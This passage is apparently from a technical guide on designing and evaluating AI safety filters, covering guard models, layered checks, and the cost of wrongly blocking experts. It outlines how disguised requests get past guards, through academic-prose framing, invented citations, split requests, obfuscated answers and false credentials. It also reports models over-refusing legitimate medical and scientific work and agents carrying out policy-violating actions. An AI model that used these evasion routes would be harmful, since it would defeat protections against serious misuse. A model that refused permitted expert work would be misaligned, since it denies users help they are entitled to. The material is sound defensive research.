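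1. **The filter flags harmless text more often in the new style than in plain wording.** This is how the guard trained only on harmful rewrites gave itself away.
2. **Recall holds up on the developer's own test but falls on unfamiliar styles.** This happened with the OR-Bench examples.
3. **The threshold has to rise close to the maximum.** Some kind of ordinary text is then getting very high scores. In an early version of Karne's experiment, thresholds rose above 0.99 because the harmless training text came from a different source than the calibration prompts.
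4. **An irrelevant addition changes the verdict.** Li and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that adding one token common in attack data raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%. For academic register, the developer could add a reference to an unrelated paper.
5. **Both kinds of error are high on new text.** *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that defences for AI agents missed 73–86% of attacks that lacked the usual surface signs, while they wrongly refused 25–71% of harmless content.

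If one of these signs appears, the developer should find which writing style causes it, add training examples in that style to the label that has few of them, and repeat the tests.

Activation probes need the same tests, because Karne retrained only guards that read text. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below 0.5 means the probes usually ranked harmless prompts as more dangerous than harmful ones. In a preliminary pilot study, training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary made the probes more robust.

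## Checks that do not rely on how the request is worded

Better training data makes a filter less dependent on wording, but a filter that reads only the request must still judge it by its wording. Other checks read the model's answer, restate the request before judging it, or compare part of the request with an outside source.

| Check | What it reads | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
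| Output filter | The answer | A classifier runs on every answer | It misses content that makes sense only alongside the request |
| Exchange classifier | The request and answer together | A larger classifier runs throughout the answer, unless a cheaper check screens first | Style can still affect its reading of both texts |
| Restated aim | A plain version of the request | Extra model calls and delay | The restatement repeats the cover story or drops real context |
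| Written policy | The request and a set of rules | Longer input, and often step-by-step reasoning | The verdict doesn't follow the rules |
| Citation check | The references | A search for each reference | Real papers can support a harmful aim, and honest users make mistakes |

### Judging the answer

An answer helps someone do harm only if it contains content they can use, however the request was worded. An output filter checks the answer for that content, so it doesn't have to infer the user's aim. It can also allow the answer if a disguised request produced only harmless background.

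An output filter can still miss harmful content in an answer written in academic prose if it has learned to treat that style as a sign of safety. Paraphrase tests by Pinneri and Louizos showed that rewording can affect the judgments of output filters too.

A formal problem statement creates a different difficulty, because the answer needn't name what the problem is about. If the food chemist asks about two loaves under storage conditions A and B, a complete answer could be "Condition B minimises the increase in firmness." Someone who reads only the answer can't tell it is about bread.

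Cunningham and colleagues found this weakness when testers got models to disguise their answers by replacing sensitive terms with innocuous ones. Some of the answers made no sense without the request. Disguises of this kind tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Academic prose probably reduces a model's ability much less, since the model learned most of its science from text in that style. It is therefore a more worrying disguise in principle, although the experiment didn't include it.

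### Judging the request and answer together

An exchange classifier first scores the request alone, then scores the request and answer together after each batch of tokens the model writes. It can therefore stop an answer partway through. It can also catch a request that a user has scattered across a long text, because the model often puts the pieces back together in its answer.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. Costs are relative to the oldest system. A "serious weakness" is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

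| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the system that uses the least compute, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score.

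Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. One find is too few to rank the system above the others, because the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 28 serious weaknesses per million attempts, which includes the rate for the oldest filters. Experts outside the testing programme also found strategies that worked broadly against the system with two classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

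A strategy counted as a serious weakness only if it worked on more than five of eight questions, so a reworded request that obtained one dangerous answer would not count. The results are therefore good evidence about general-purpose jailbreaks but weaker evidence about a single request disguised in academic language.

On harmless scientific requests, the probe alone raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers did. This difference is not visible in the refusal rates for all traffic.

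### Restating the aim before judging it

A guard can also restate a request in plain words and then judge the restatement. Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*, built a system that does this without training a new model:

1. One model writes five plainer versions of the request, with instructions to keep the user's objective.
2. Four other models score the original and each new version for risk, from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each text.
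3. If any text averages 6 or more, the system blocks the request. If all six are below 3, it passes the original on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, it adds a warning. If the plainer versions scored higher on average than the original, it sends the riskiest version to the model, because a safety-trained model is more likely to refuse a harmful request in plain words.

The system stopped 91% of attacks on an uncensored version of Llama 3 and all attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the plainer versions, it stopped 51% and 65%. The attacks included fictional framing and ciphers, so the result may not carry over to academic prose. It refused 8% and 12% of sensitive but harmless requests from OR-Bench, about two percentage points more than with no defence. An older method that infers a single intention refused 46% and 38% of them.

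These figures may be optimistic, because five versions and four scorers gave the best result among the settings that Wang and colleagues compared on one of the same attacks. Adding a fifth scorer reduced the share of those attacks stopped from 85% to 66% and raised wrongful refusals from 8% to 32%. A system this sensitive to its settings needs testing on new attacks. It also takes a lot of computation, with 24 scoring calls for every request.

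In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 to write a short analysis of a prompt's framing and aim before giving its verdict. The share of disguised harmful prompts it caught rose from 51% to 92%. But the reported precision implies that the share of harmless prompts with a similar structure that it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 7% to 28%. One of these harmless prompts asked an "editor" to review a controversial academic article.

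A guard that misstates the user's aim can reach the wrong verdict as a direct result. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected human descriptions of the user's aim for 1,275 difficult prompts and trained guards to write such a description before judging. In the simplest version, 64% of the errors on one test and 69% on another were harmful prompts labelled safe. The guard's description often repeated the prompt's cover story. Lin and colleagues report the same problem. When their guard missed a harmful prompt, its analysis typically described the aim as "educational" or "benign", which is the impression a research disguise is meant to give.

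Restating a request can also remove the part that makes it harmless, as when a guard restates a question about treating a poisoning as a question about the poison. Such an error matters more in the system that *SAID* (2025) describes, which splits a request into its core aims and rejects the whole request if the model refuses any one of them. One bad restatement is then enough to block an honest user.

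A guard can restate a request correctly and still label it wrongly. Ferrao and colleagues found cases where two guards described a prompt's aim in nearly the same words but gave opposite labels, because alarming words in the prompt had affected one of them. Rewarding a guard for accurate descriptions as well as correct labels raised its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.818 to 0.836 across five benchmarks, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4. The guard took about 25 milliseconds per prompt, so restating a request needn't be slow.

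A guard can also reason without writing out its reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that such a guard missed 3.3% of harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak collection and flagged 9.05% of harmless ones. That false positive rate would be too high for ordinary traffic, but the harmless prompts in this collection were written to look like jailbreaks.

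### Guards that apply a written policy

A written policy can define harm by what a request would achieve, regardless of how it is worded, and a developer can change the policy without retraining the guard model. But gpt-oss-safeguard, which works this way, missed 45% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered in Karne's test.

One reason may be that guards don't always follow the policy they are given. *LPG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed from the policy only the rules that each unsafe example broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned step by step. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply policies, did so in only 36%. In the remaining cases, something other than the removed rules determined the verdict, possibly the example's style.

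*SafePyramid* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when it received one rule at a time than when it had to apply a full policy. A developer could therefore select only the few rules relevant to each request, or run a separate check for each rule, which would cost more.

### Checking citations

Software can check whether a cited paper exists, which would expose the invented sources that InfoFlood and similar methods use. But the check reveals little about the user's aim. People can cite real papers in support of a harmful request, and Ge and colleagues found that real papers worked slightly better than invented ones on most models. A real paper also may not support the claim it is cited for.

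Honest users also give references that don't match the database. They misremember titles, copy errors from other papers, paste references that a chatbot invented, and cite work too new to be listed. If, for example, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and 30% of disguised requests and 3% of honest ones contain an unmatched reference, then such a reference makes a request ten times as likely to be harmful. The chance is still only about one in 1,000, so a filter that blocked every request with an unmatched reference would almost always be blocking an honest user.

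A useful check is to score the request twice, with and without its citations. If the risk score is higher without them, the filter was counting the citations as a sign of safety, and the developer can use the higher score. This check doesn't require searching for the cited papers and works equally well whether they are real or invented. It doesn't work when the request's meaning depends on the cited work, such as when it asks the model to reproduce a method from a paper.

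### Whether combined checks fail separately

If two checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful requests, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Two checks that each miss 20% would together miss 4% if their misses were unrelated, but 12% if *ρ* were 0.5.

False alarms also add up when a system blocks every request that either of two checks flags. Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven request monitors. With each monitor's threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But the pair's false positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116.

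When the two monitors had to share a 1% budget, the best pair leaked 163, more than the best monitor alone. Correlated misses were only part of the reason. The pair would have leaked 149 even if their misses had been unrelated, because both monitors needed stricter thresholds to stay within the budget. When the monitors' rankings were averaged instead, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard leaked 133 and were the only pair to beat the best single monitor.

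In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, and tested them against attackers who adapt to each defence. When the guard model, which blocked almost everything, is left out, the correlation between any two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The safeguards did tend to fail on the same requests, but the study can't show that a shared weakness was the cause.

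The complete stacks did worse than expected from the layers' separate results. With six layers and no guard model, 57% of attacks succeeded. The expected rate was 47%, and the best of those layers alone allowed 65%. Adding the guard model as a seventh layer lowered the rate to 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. The seven layers also left 83 of 100 harmless requests unanswered, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own.

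The available figures don't show that output checks fail more independently than request checks. In OpenAI's biology results for GPT-5.6, the monitor missed 12.3% of cases when it read the prompt and 10.3% when it read the answer. If these misses were unrelated, 1.3% of cases would have got past both checks, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.4. In cybersecurity the implied correlation is about 0.8. By the same calculation, the misses of Karne's best pair of request monitors at their original thresholds have a correlation of about 0.3. The tests are too different for a close comparison, and OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, but reading the answer clearly doesn't make the misses independent.

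Adding a check that uses a different method may help more than adding one that reads a different text. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe and classifier stopped more attacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a larger difference among checks on actions proposed by AI agents. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, about five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were unrelated. A set of pattern-matching rules and one judge both missed the same 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%.

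The rules and the judges receive the same actions as input, so the difference must come from how they judge them. However, nobody tried to evade the rules in this test, and the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection from subjects they weren't written for. Yang also found that adding rules cut the rule set's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that the judges had let through. A developer should therefore evaluate a new check by what it adds to the existing ones, not by its accuracy alone.

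### A choice for a general chatbot

Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges a day and its developer will accept wrongly blocking 500 of them, or 0.05%. The best-supported choice is to run a probe on every exchange and have an exchange classifier check the ones it sends on. If the probe sends on 5.5% of traffic, the classifier handles 55,000 exchanges a day.

At that volume, the developer can also restate the aim. Scoring restatements with 24 calls each would take 1.3 million calls a day instead of 24 million. Given the false positives in Reflect-Guard, the restated aim should count toward a combined score but not block an exchange by itself. The developer would set one threshold for the combined score, so all the checks share the budget of 500.

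The probe needs the most careful testing, because the second stage checks only the exchanges the probe passes on. If the probe passes on 95% of harmful exchanges in plain wording but 80% in academic wording, the whole system can't catch more than 80% of the academic ones. Lowering the probe's threshold can help and has relatively little downside, because the extra exchanges go to a closer check instead of being refused. The paired-wording test should use academic answers as well as academic requests. A citation search adds little here, so the developer can leave it out.

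### A choice for a research agent

A research agent may turn one request into dozens of searches, notes and tool calls, each harmless when read alone. *GLiGuard* (2026) acknowledges that its own guard, which reads each prompt separately, misses some prompts that are harmful only in context. Checking every step strictly would interrupt too many harmless tasks, because false alarms accumulate. If errors are independent, a 1% false positive rate per step would interrupt 39% of harmless 50-step tasks, and a 0.1% rate would still interrupt 5%. The developer should therefore set the acceptable false positive rate for the whole task.

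The agent's system could restate the aim once, at the start, and store that statement with the task record. Rules and one language-model judge would then check tool calls, since Yang's results favour this combination over two judges. The judge should be separate from the agent. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out about 15% of the tool calls that broke a policy even when it was given the policy, while a guard trained to catch such calls let through about 8%.

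A further check should periodically review the record of the task so far, because a harmful aim may become visible only when several steps are read together. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports accuracies of 89% and 72% on two benchmarks for a guard that judges a whole interaction against a user's policy. Because these guards make mistakes, an alarm at this stage should pause the task for a closer check instead of ending it.

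The final report brings the scattered pieces together, so it should get the most compute-intensive check. An exchange classifier should assess it alongside the user's original request and the restated aim before the user receives any of the report.

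## How to measure what a filter costs legitimate experts

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests a day, and 2% of them come from scientists, doctors and security engineers asking about their work. If the filter blocks 30% of these 20,000 requests and none of the others, it makes 6,000 mistakes a day. The overall false positive rate is only 0.6%, which many developers would accept, but an expert who sends ten requests a day will have three of them blocked on average.

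The overall rate hides this because it weights each group by how many requests it sends:

overall rate = (share from experts × rate for experts) + (share from others × rate for others)

If experts send 2% of harmless requests, and a filter blocks 30% of theirs but none of anyone else's, the overall rate of wrongly blocked requests is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.6%. A filter that blocked 0.6% of everybody's harmless requests would have the same overall rate, but experts would barely notice it. Developers should therefore report a separate rate for each professional group. They can group real requests by subject or by users' verified profession, or run the filter on questions written by practitioners. Grouping by subject is easiest, but it mixes professionals with students and curious members of the public, who tend to ask simpler questions.

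Because harmful requests are rare, most flags in the expert group will also be wrong. If another 50 requests a day are harmful but look like expert work, and the filter catches 40 of them, only 40 of its 6,040 flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only 40 of the 20,000 harmless expert requests, or 0.2%. The number of requests a filter blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it prevents.

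### What counts as a cost

A wrong refusal can deprive an expert of much more than one answer. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design project stops the whole project. If each step had an independent 30% chance of being wrongly refused, only 17% of harmless five-step projects would finish.

A fallback usually hinders experts less than a refusal, because a weaker model still answers. The same filter can produce either result, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. In Claude's apps, a blocked request normally gets a fallback. Customers who use the API, the interface for connecting their own software to the model, get no answer unless they have set up a fallback themselves. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written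 anything, including legitimate requests blocked by mistake. This policy is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filter.

Some experts switch to another model when a filter blocks their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models then refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models. When such users leave, the developer sees fewer wrong blocks in its own traffic and could mistake the drop for an improvement. Testing the filter on a fixed set of expert prompts avoids this problem.

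### Why a refusal rate misranks models

RefusalBench, published in May 2026, has 141 protein-design prompts in 47 matched triples. Each triple sets the same task for three different proteins. The benign tier uses human proteins with no biosecurity concerns. The borderline tier uses proteins from pathogens that require high-containment laboratories or that the World Health Organization lists as priorities, and the dual-use tier uses toxins or proteins from the most tightly controlled pathogens. Prompts in the three tiers have similar lengths, and no technical keyword appears in only one tier. RefusalBench varies the risk while keeping the style the same, which is the reverse of a paired-wording test.

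Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt to 19 models five times. The share of prompts refused ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. To find out whether models refused the right prompts, the researchers used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

*J* = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often, including when it refuses everything or nothing.

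| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All prompts refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

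Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts but hardly distinguished between the tiers. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J* but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so most of the increase came from refusing more benign prompts, which doesn't improve safety.

*J* counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though these prompts describe legitimate research and a scientist authorised to do that research would call the refusal a mistake. Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated a second version, which replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 requests that have an explicit harmful aim and no protective purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922, because it refuses nearly all of the harmful requests and answers most of the research ones. Whether Gemini is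 well calibrated or too permissive depends on who should have access to dual-use research. A developer has to settle that question before it can interpret *J*, and should publish both refusal rates alongside the score.

Even a refusal rate for one profession can average out large differences. The four Claude models in the study refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes, though both concerned human proteins. The same filter would therefore refuse an enzyme engineer far more often than a structural biologist. Models also gave hedged or partial answers to roughly another 18% of benign prompts, which a count of refusals leaves out.

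### Expert-written questions in three risk tiers

RefusalBench covers a narrow field, protein design, and all its prompts come from templates. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents a SecureBio benchmark that covers more of biology and sounds more like real users. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. 249 concern a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern dual-use research that verified scientists might need. The other 144 are harmless, though many are deliberately close to the boundary. The specialists varied the framing, directness and tone, from academic to casual or urgent, to catch models that rely on alarming words.

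Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and counted a refusal as correct for the first two tiers. The rate of correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Their wrong refusals clustered in topics close to the boundary.

A filter can catch more harmful requests without wrongly refusing many more harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% since the first run, while the rate at which it answered harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two points. Nearly all its refusals now came from an API filter, which had produced none in the first run. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's correct refusals fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Published results can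 go out of date within weeks, so developers need to repeat these tests whenever a filter changes.

A near-perfect score on the harmless prompts doesn't show that a filter's false positive rate is close to zero. Even if a filter blocked none of 144 prompts drawn at random from experts' real requests, its true false positive rate could be as high as 2%, at the 95% confidence level. In the example of 20,000 expert requests a day, that would mean 400 legitimate requests wrongly blocked each day.

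BioTIER's harmless prompts are also shorter and more conceptual than its harmful ones. A filter could score well on BioTIER by treating practical detail as suspicious and still block scientists, whose questions are often practical and detailed. GPT-5.5's results are consistent with this. It answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts but refused 57.9% of RefusalBench's benign ones, which ask for working methods.

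Kimi K2.6 is harder to explain, because it refused almost every prompt in RefusalBench but less than 30% of the prompts it should have refused in BioTIER. The companies hosting the model may add filters of their own. Saebo and colleagues traced all ten refusals by another open-weight model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, to such filters. A test result therefore describes a model as served by a particular host, and the developer should test the model through the host its users use.

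### Saying who is asking

Experts who run into a filter often explain their job. CyberDualEval, published in November 2026, tested whether this helps. It made three requests about each of 430 software vulnerabilities: to explain the flaw, to demonstrate that it exists, and to build a working attack. Three security researchers rated each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would take less work to turn into an attack.

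Developers can choose which levels to allow, so the same benchmark can test a strict policy or a loose one. In the main analysis, explanations and demonstrations rated 1 or 2 count as safe. Saebo and colleagues then calculate "refusal quality", which has the same form as *J*. A crude rule that allows every explanation and refuses everything else would score 0.733, higher than any of the ten models tested. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

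To test context, the researchers added an introduction to the requests for 50 of the vulnerabilities. It described the user as a student with a lab assignment, an engineer securing the company's own software, a tester working for a client, or a researcher running a benchmark. The behavior of three of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changed little.

Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests when they came with an introduction, 37.0–50.7% compared with 53.4% without one, and still refused every risky request. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. The subset has only 73 safe and 77 risky requests, and each model answered each version once. The smallest changes amount to two or three requests and could be chance. The largest changes, 12 fewer safe answers from Opus 5.5 and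 26 fewer refusals from Terra, are less likely to be chance.

Weidener and colleagues found a similar effect in biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of harmless requests, up from 41.7%, when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. The comparison used only 12 harmless prompts, sent five times each. Refusals may have risen because the filter's training data contained many jailbreaks with false credentials and few requests from honest researchers who mentioned their jobs. If so, treating credentials as suspicious is the same kind of shortcut as treating academic wording as suspicious.

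Developers can test whether stating a profession changes the filter's decisions by running each expert prompt with and without a sentence about the user's job. If adding the sentence increases wrong refusals, the filter penalises honest users for explaining themselves. If it reduces correct refusals, anyone can get a harmful request past the filter by typing it. Developers who want the filter to take a user's profession into account have to verify it.

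### How Claude Fable 5 came to block medical questions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters also covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

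Complaints followed quickly, and The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) covered the problem the day after the launch. According to Silicon Canals, the filter blocked questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that it triggered in new sessions where the only input was "Hello". According to Anthropic's help page, the filter also checks files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, which may explain the researcher's report. A disease modeller's files could set it off before the user has asked anything.

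Outside testers got very different figures depending on what they asked, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects several of them. In tests by Artificial Analysis, which cover a broad mix of tasks, the older model took over on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures and Anthropic's 5% can all be accurate, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

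On GPQA Diamond, the science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The older model was an adequate substitute for exam questions like these, but it would be a worse one for research that needs the newer model's abilities.

The most detailed outside study came in July. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, ran the model through the API on eight medical benchmarks and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the questions on six of them:

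| Benchmark | Type of question | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Interpreting images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Drawing conclusions from research abstracts | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medical exams | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with clinical images | 8.0% |

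On the four text benchmarks, GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions. On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused came from the first stage of the licensing exam, which covers basic science.

Okonkwo and colleagues also tested whether the prompt's wording caused the refusals. The original RareBench prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system helping a specialist. Replacing it with a plain request for likely diagnoses recovered only 104 of the 1,115 refused cases. Refusals depended more on the disease than on the wording. With the plain request, Fable 5 still refused 99.7% of cases in a collection made up mostly of inherited metabolic disorders, but 48.8% in another, where the cases it answered were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. The study attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they match the total number of refusals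 only for the plain request. The filter seems to have reacted mainly to subject here, so training it on a wider range of wordings would probably have done little for these doctors.

Anthropic said it blocked so broadly because it was worried that well-resourced groups would use the model for dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. A filter that blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons might therefore no longer be enough. In August, Anthropic added that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including users with no interest in biology. It also argued that harmful and legitimate aims are hard to tell apart in this field, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

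The critics' best evidence is that the filter blocked ordinary material. Okonkwo and colleagues argue that exam questions and routine diagnoses don't resemble the dual-use research Anthropic described. Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, mostly because it refused them, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. Blocking an answer that is freely available from other models burdens the user and prevents almost no harm. Anthropic could reply that it never considered these questions dangerous, and that its filter couldn't yet distinguish them from dangerous ones.

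On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for what the filter should block, with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and retrained the filter on new examples. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. This supports the critics' view that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, although it doesn't show that Anthropic could have made the change before launch.

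The 85% reduction in fallbacks is a poor measure of the change for professional scientists. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 fallbacks a day, 800 from the general public and 200 from professional biologists. An 85% reduction leaves 150. If all of those came from the biologists, their fallbacks would have fallen by only 25%. The real reduction may well be uneven, because Anthropic expected the main gains in everyday health questions, education and clinical work, and the filter still blocks much of virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's help page still advises against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research.

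Anthropic also says it checked that the new filter would generally still trigger on harmful and dual-use research. Publishing recall before and after the change, at each level of risk, would show whether the reduction came from a more accurate filter or just a looser one.

### Weighing misses against blocked work

Once a developer knows both error rates, it can choose a threshold by comparing costs:

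total cost = (harmful requests missed × cost of a miss) + (harmless requests blocked × cost of a block)

Suppose a filter handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the developer is considering three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 200 |
| Medium | 20 | 2,000 |
| Low | 10 | 12,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium prevents 20 misses and adds 1,800 wrong blocks, or 90 for each miss prevented. Lowering it from medium to low prevents another 10 misses and adds 10,000 wrong blocks, or 1,000 for each. The medium threshold is therefore best if a miss is between 90 and 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong block. The high threshold is better if the ratio is below 90, and the low threshold is better if it is above 1,000.

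If a wrong block wastes $20 of a scientist's time, the two limits are $1,800 and $20,000 per miss. The cost of a miss is much harder to estimate. If one miss in a million leads to a disaster that costs $100 billion, the average miss costs $100,000, and the low threshold is best. At one in a billion, the average miss costs $100, and the high threshold is best. Developers can measure how many people a filter blocks, but nobody has measured the chance that a miss leads to disaster, and the choice of threshold depends mostly on that chance.

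The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when

*p* > cost of a block ÷ (cost of a block + cost of a miss)

If blocking a harmless request costs $20 and allowing a harmful one costs $100,000, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 1 in 5,000. A developer could therefore be right to block a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

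Choosing the threshold with the highest *J* also implicitly assumes how many wrong blocks are as bad as one miss. It minimizes the combined harm from misses and wrong blocks only when one miss is as bad as (1 − *h*) ÷ *h* wrong blocks, where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful. With 100 harmful requests in a million, that is 9,999 wrong blocks per miss. In this example, *J* is highest at the low threshold, but a developer who considers one miss as bad as 500 wrong blocks should choose the medium one.

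The harm from wrongly blocking a legitimate request and the harm from missing a dangerous one both depend on what happens after a flag. A good fallback makes a wrong block less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold. A block also prevents less harm if the user can get the same help elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 BioTIER prompts that models should refuse, though they didn't check whether the answers were accurate or usable. Estimates of the harm from a miss should therefore include only the harm that the user couldn't have done with other tools, which researchers call *uplift*.

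### Two kinds of evidence about uplift

Anthropic says its capability assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If so, a harmful request that gets past the filter could do very serious harm, and a low threshold for biology would be reasonable.

A randomised trial from February 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks, though some individual steps showed signs of improvement. Marshall and colleagues note that so few participants in either group completed the full sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

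These findings are compatible because they concern different models, people and outcomes. The trial used models from about a year before Fable 5, which Anthropic says can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Its participants were novices, while Anthropic is also concerned about well-resourced groups that may already employ trained scientists. Some people with training do attempt misuse, as *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reported from Anthropic's own case studies. A model's help might save a skilled biologist months even if it is useless to a beginner who can't handle the equipment.

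The trial measured what people achieved at the bench, including where their practical work went wrong, whereas a capability assessment measures what the model can do, even if a user would fail to carry out its advice. The trial is therefore better evidence of how much AI helped real people, but only for novices using older models. Anthropic's assessment covers the right model but doesn't measure how much more a malicious user would achieve with it.

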